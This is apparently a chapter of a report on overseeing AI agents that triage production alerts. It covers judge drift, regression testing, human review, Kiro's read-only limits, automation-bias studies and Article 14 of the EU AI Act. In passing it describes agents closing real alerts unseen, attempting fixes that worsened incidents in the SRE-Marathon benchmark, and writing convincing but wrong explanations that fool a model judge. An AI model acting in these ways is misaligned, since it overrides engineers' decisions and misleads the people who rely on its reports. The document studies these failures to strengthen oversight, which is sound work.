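*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) stresses that the correction works only as long as a and b stay the same. They can change when a supplier updates the judge's model, or when only the agent changes.

Suppose the shop gives its agent a new model that writes more convincing explanations but is right no more often. The judge now accepts 50% of the wrong answers instead of 30%, so the score rises from 69% to 77%. The team applies its old correction and gets 72%, which looks like a gain of 12 points, although the agent is still right only 60% of the time.

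To guard against this, the team can regularly run the judge on a fixed set of human-graded answers, which shows whether the judge has changed. It can also have people grade a fresh sample from every new version of the agent, which shows whether the judge treats the new answers differently.

### Re-testing after a change

A new model, a reworded prompt, a new tool or an edited runbook can change how an agent behaves. Papapanagiotou recommends keeping numbered versions of both the prompts and the test cases, so that a team can tell which changed between two scores. When Claude Opus 4.5 appeared, Datadog ran its full library within days and found that some types of investigation had improved and others had worsened.

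A partial test can miss a drop in performance. Datadog's team recently tried a new way for the agent to reason about its tools, and results on a small set of cases looked great. The company's weekly full run showed that performance had fallen.

Versions of an agent should be compared case by case. If a new version of the shop's agent fixes 45 of 1,000 cases and breaks 40, the total number of cases it passes rises by five. But the shop should not install it if all 40 broken cases involve foreign payments. Datadog groups its cases by technology, type of problem and difficulty for this reason.

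Some cases will change by chance, since many pass on one run and fail on the next. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore runs each task several times and counts only tasks that switch between being solved every time and failing at least once. It then uses McNemar's test to check whether the changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. If 15 of 20 changed cases got worse, for example, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

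Replay tests can miss failures caused by changes to the monitored system. If an engineer renames the metric for failed payments, replay cases recorded earlier still contain the old name, so the agent keeps passing them while the monitor reports a failure rate of 0%. Only a fault injected into the current system will show that the alert no longer arrives, so the team should inject one whenever a release changes the telemetry a monitor reads.

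## Human review of agent output

Even a well-tested agent will make mistakes on live alerts, so most companies have people check at least part of its work. How much this helps depends on whether reviewers check the outputs that contain mistakes and whether they notice the mistakes.

### Four kinds of review

An engineer can review an agent's work at four points, and each exposes different errors.

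| Review | What the engineer sees | Errors she can catch | Errors she cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a monitor | A new rule, before it runs | A wrong metric, a threshold that is too high, a total that hides a region | Faults for which the agent wrote no rule |
| Approving an action | A proposed repair, or a request to delete a monitor | A harmful or needless change | A real alert that the agent closed without proposing a change |
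| Checking a diagnosis | The agent's explanation and its evidence | A claim that the data contradicts, a cause that does not fit the symptoms | A real alert that the agent never passed on |
| Sampling closed cases | Some of the alerts that the agent dismissed | Real alerts that the agent took for noise | Faults that triggered no alert |

If the shop's triage agent wrongly closes the 14:05 alert as card fraud, the shop can discover the mistake only later, by reviewing a sample of closed cases. The shop could instead require an engineer's approval before the agent closes an alert. But she would then have to look at all 1,000 alerts a year again, and the agent was supposed to spare her most of them.

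Human checking is common, at least among the teams surveyed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). Of these teams, 74% use human checking to evaluate their agents and 52% use model judges. The shares come from only 31 respondents, whose agents work in many industries. The paper's abstract states that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could name several methods, so their answers don't show which method they depend on most.

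Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and those that used a model judge combined it with human review. The judge scores its confidence in each answer, and experts review the answers with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. Without that sample, a team would not find out when its judge was confident but wrong.

### Triage at Kiro

The Kiro team at Amazon lets its agent investigate alone but leaves the decisions to people. Somarouthu describes a Sunday night on which an alarm fired at 2:33 because a model's responses were stopping midway. The monitoring software opened a ticket, and another program started an agent session for it. At 2:46 the agent reported that either a bug or a change in capacity was stalling the responses, that customers were affected, and that the evidence ruled out other explanations. It also recommended a next step. The on-call engineer read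 this and replied with one sentence telling the agent whether to escalate the problem to another team or deal with the bug.

Several rules limit the harm the agent can do. By default, its accounts can only read data, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. Every claim it posts links to the query that produced it, so an engineer can rerun it. The agent has to test competing explanations before it states a conclusion. Only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity, so an alert that the agent wrongly classifies as harmless stays open until a person closes it. Automated checks also look for wrong arithmetic, outdated alarm states and duplicate tickets, which engineers previously had to find themselves.

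Engineers can use the links to check whether a claim matches the data, but not whether the agent ran the right queries. If the shop's agent had followed the same rules, its claim that the checkout logs contained no errors would have linked to a real search with no results. The engineer would still have had to think of grouping the rejected payments by reason. Somarouthu writes that people trust output they can verify, but gives no figures for how often engineers do verify it or how often the diagnoses are wrong. An engineer who has just been woken by an alarm has good reason to accept a finished explanation.

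### How often reviewers catch errors

Measurements of how often on-call engineers catch an agent's mistakes seem to be lacking, so the best evidence comes from other work.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), a specialist changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, a specialist corrected a wrong answer after seeing a correct AI estimate.

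The AI's advice still reduced the mean error of the estimates from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. A team that looked only at this average would miss the 38 judgements that the advice made worse.

The 7% probably understates how often wrong advice overturns a right judgement, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or the specialist was wrong from the start. But some judgements may have changed regardless of the advice, since a specialist who estimates 24% one day may estimate 26% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task unaided. The specialists had only ten seconds for half the assessments. Time pressure did not make overturned judgements more frequent, but their average error rose from 19 to 28 percentage points.

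A controlled study of code review is closer to approving a monitor. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 defects in 12 small programs and had 29 experienced developers review them. Some reviews started from scratch, and others started from a review written by GPT-4. A third group started from a review that listed every planted defect, which the researchers told the developers an AI had written.

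Developers who started from GPT-4's review found a median of 50% of the planted defects, the same as those who worked unaided. But GPT-4's reviews had already identified 42% of the defects on average, so the developers added very little. In the break-even calculation, h is 50%, and h′, the share of the AI's misses that people catch, is only about 14%. This figure is rough because it combines a median with an average and assumes that the developers kept every correct point. They kept 89% of all the points GPT-4 made and mostly looked at the lines it had mentioned. Reviews took 56 minutes on average with GPT-4's help and 42 without, though the difference could be chance.

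The third group usually reported all the planted defects, which shows that developers will pass on a good review. The researchers never gave them deliberately false comments, so the experiment did not test how well they would reject a bad review.

GPT-4 is an old model, and AI reviewers have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested newer agents on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a known bug. In its first five comments, the best agent caught 47.7% of the bugs with a model from February 2026 and 71.9% with one from July. It found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after accepting the change.

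If reviewers still caught only 14% of what such an agent missed, the agent and the reviewers together would find about 76% of the bugs. Developers alone found 50% in the older experiment, although the bugs in the two studies differ. A good enough agent can therefore make up for inattentive reviewers. But Yang and colleagues found that performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the rest of the system. Monitors also depend on such knowledge, as the shop's lost region showed.

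### What engineers choose to check

Reviewers rarely check everything, so it matters which parts of the output they doubt. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) describe an agent they built to diagnose faults and post a summary with recommended repairs in a team's chat. They caused ten faults in a test system and showed some of the summaries to six engineers at the company where they developed the agent. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned the repairs. One said they would fully trust the summary if it left the repairs out.

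Their doubts about the repairs were justified, because two of the ten sets of recommendations failed the researchers' test of whether an engineer could carry them out. One of the two included a command for a registry that did not hold the program. No diagnosis failed outright, but two were only partly right. An experienced engineer who decided the final scores lowered four that both raters had put at the maximum. In one of these cases, the agent had named the program that kept crashing but overlooked a reference to its configuration.

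ARGUS also gives each diagnosis a confidence label, based on the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of other sources, such as runbooks, that contributed. Both partly right diagnoses receive the highest label, "Very High", while three fully correct ones receive only "High" because some of their tool calls failed. The label measures how smoothly the agent collected evidence, and an engineer could easily mistake it for the chance that the diagnosis is right.

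One engineer described a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that a server could not download a program. An automatic clean-up rule had deleted the program, but ARGUS had no access to the cloud account that contained the rule. Nothing in the summary showed that part of the explanation was missing. An engineer who questions only the repairs is likely to overlook such a gap. However, Senja and colleagues only interviewed engineers about the summaries and did not test whether the engineers would notice a wrong diagnosis.

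Developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them, 12 from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their checking afterwards, and some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A reviewer would take a similar shortcut by approving a monitoring rule because it loads and its description makes sense. A rule with a misspelt metric meets both conditions, so the reviewer should ask for proof that the monitor has fired during an injected fault.

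### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

An engineer might resist bad advice better if she wrote down her own view before reading the agent's. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order for code review but did not test it. The pathology experiment did not test it either, because the specialists gave their own estimates at least two weeks before they saw the advice.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help, and some had to record a provisional answer before they saw the AI's findings. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first therefore protects people from some bad advice but also makes them ignore some good advice. It is most useful when the agent is often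 wrong and the engineer is good at the task.

Engineers may prefer to see the AI's review first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers tried two versions of an AI reviewer. They generally preferred the version that started with its review over the one that waited for questions, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

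Triage also takes longer when engineers diagnose an alert before reading the agent's summary. At STCLab, an engineer's first look at an alert took 15 to 20 minutes before the team started using the agent and now takes under two. If engineers made their own diagnosis first for one alert in ten, chosen at random, the average would rise to at most four minutes. The team could then measure how often the engineers' conclusions differ from the agent's, which it cannot learn from engineers who have already read the summary.

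### How much people can review

Ramp's agents wrote more than a thousand monitors in a few weeks. Reviewing a thousand monitors at five minutes each takes 83 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work for one engineer. If she can spare two hours a week, she will need almost ten months, and by then the agents will have written many more.

In five minutes, a reviewer can read a query and its threshold, but can hardly look up the metric's normal value, let alone inject a fault. Corrections add to the work. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent to fix one problem, they had to review the whole result again because the agent might have changed something else. If half of the thousand monitors need one correction and a second five-minute review, the total review time rises from 83 hours to 125.

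A team that cannot keep up with reviews may approve monitors without reading them properly. The record will still show that an engineer approved every monitor, so colleagues who rely on it will wrongly believe that each one was properly reviewed.

### Concentrating review on a few cases

One proposal is to have people review only the cases that matter. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, using an early-stage agent system for auditing company accounts. They ran the system 220 times on invented documents, and their monitors produced 10,453 findings about its behaviour. Fixed rules classed 243 of these (2.3%) as critical and sent them to people, leaving the rest to automatic tracking. At five minutes per finding, this would cut review time from 871 hours to 20.

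The result is weaker than it sounds because only 23 of the 243 critical findings were about the system itself. The other 220 were about missing documents that had never existed. The test software had counted hidden files created by the Mac operating system, so every run appeared to lack ten documents.

The rules also classed as marginal 10,057 findings that pointed to a serious defect. The system read every document as if it were an invoice, one of two defects that prevented it from detecting any accounting errors. The researchers knew about both defects before the test, but a reviewer who did not know about them and received only the critical findings would have seen none of these 10,057.

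Boston and colleagues planted an accounting error in 100 of the runs, and the findings from those runs looked the same as those from clean runs. They take this to show that basic defects in immature systems can hide smaller errors. It also means their experiment cannot show that people may safely ignore the other 98% of findings.

A rule that selects cases for review has its own detection rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 monitors cannot fire. The rule selects 100 monitors, including 12 of the broken ones, and the engineer who reviews them recognises half of those 12. She finds six, and 14 remain in use. If she reviewed 100 monitors at random, she would find only one on average, because only about two of them would be broken. Even if she recognised every broken monitor she reviewed, she would find only the 12 that the rule selected.

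The shop could choose which monitors to review by how much a missed fault would cost, which does not depend on the agent's rating of its own work. An engineer might spend an hour on each of the 30 monitors that protect payments and orders, including a test with an injected fault. That would take 30 hours, less than half the time needed to skim all thousand. She could then check a random sample of the remaining monitors for errors, although finding rare ones can require checking hundreds.

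### Loss of skill

Engineers gain the skills to judge a diagnosis by making diagnoses themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how automation in industrial plants takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when it fails, often under unusual conditions. They then need more skill than usual but have had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

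If five engineers share the shop's 100 real alerts a year, each investigates 20. If an agent handles all but five, each engineer investigates one a year, probably a hard one. Kiro's engineers are already moving in this direction. Somarouthu says they now review finished investigations at night instead of starting them.

Medicine offers some evidence that skills can decline quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the software, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% in the months afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain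 part of the drop.

It is not known whether on-call engineers lose skill in the same way. Agents can also help people with work that is new to them. An engineer who had joined the company three months earlier told Senja and colleagues that a summary from ARGUS explained a fault in an unfamiliar messaging system well enough to show the next step. Interviewees estimated that the summaries saved 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar faults and two to five minutes on routine ones. However, the engineers who gain the most from a summary are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

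Engineers can keep in practice by diagnosing some alerts before they see the agent's answer. They can also practice on injected faults if the team switches the agent off during the exercise. Managers may be tempted to count the time spent on both as waste when the agent is doing well.

### Agents as first responders

Boris Tane, who founded the monitoring company Baselime, wants agents to respond to alerts before an engineer gets involved. Lorin Hochstein, a reliability engineer who has worked at Netflix, expects agents to lead to new kinds of incidents.

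The main argument for Tane's view is speed. Kiro's agent had a diagnosis within 14 minutes, when an engineer might not yet have started investigating at that hour. People also ignore alerts, as Splunk's survey showed, so an agent does not have to be perfect to improve on current practice.

Hochstein's expectation fits his 2017 conjecture that once a system is fairly reliable, most of its major incidents involve either someone's attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour in a component meant to improve reliability. An agent that answers alerts is such a component, and it may also attempt fixes. In the deliberately overloaded SRE-Marathon benchmark, such attempts sometimes made things worse.

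Both sides could be right, because the benefits and the harm would appear in different incidents. Suppose an agent saves 13 minutes on each of 100 incidents a year, or nearly 22 hours in total. One new incident that lasts a full day because the agent keeps closing the alert would cancel that gain. Such an incident might not happen for several years, so a successful first year would not settle the dispute.

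Tane's argument is strong if engineers still see every alert, as they do at STCLab, but much weaker if the agent is also allowed to close alerts that no person has seen.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output (automation bias), to disregard or override that output, and to stop the system. The article does not specify what share of errors they must catch.

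The shop's triage agent would almost certainly not count as high-risk. However, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, and the Act's introductory text gives fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example. An agent that decides which of those alarms reach a person might fall under Article 14. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027.
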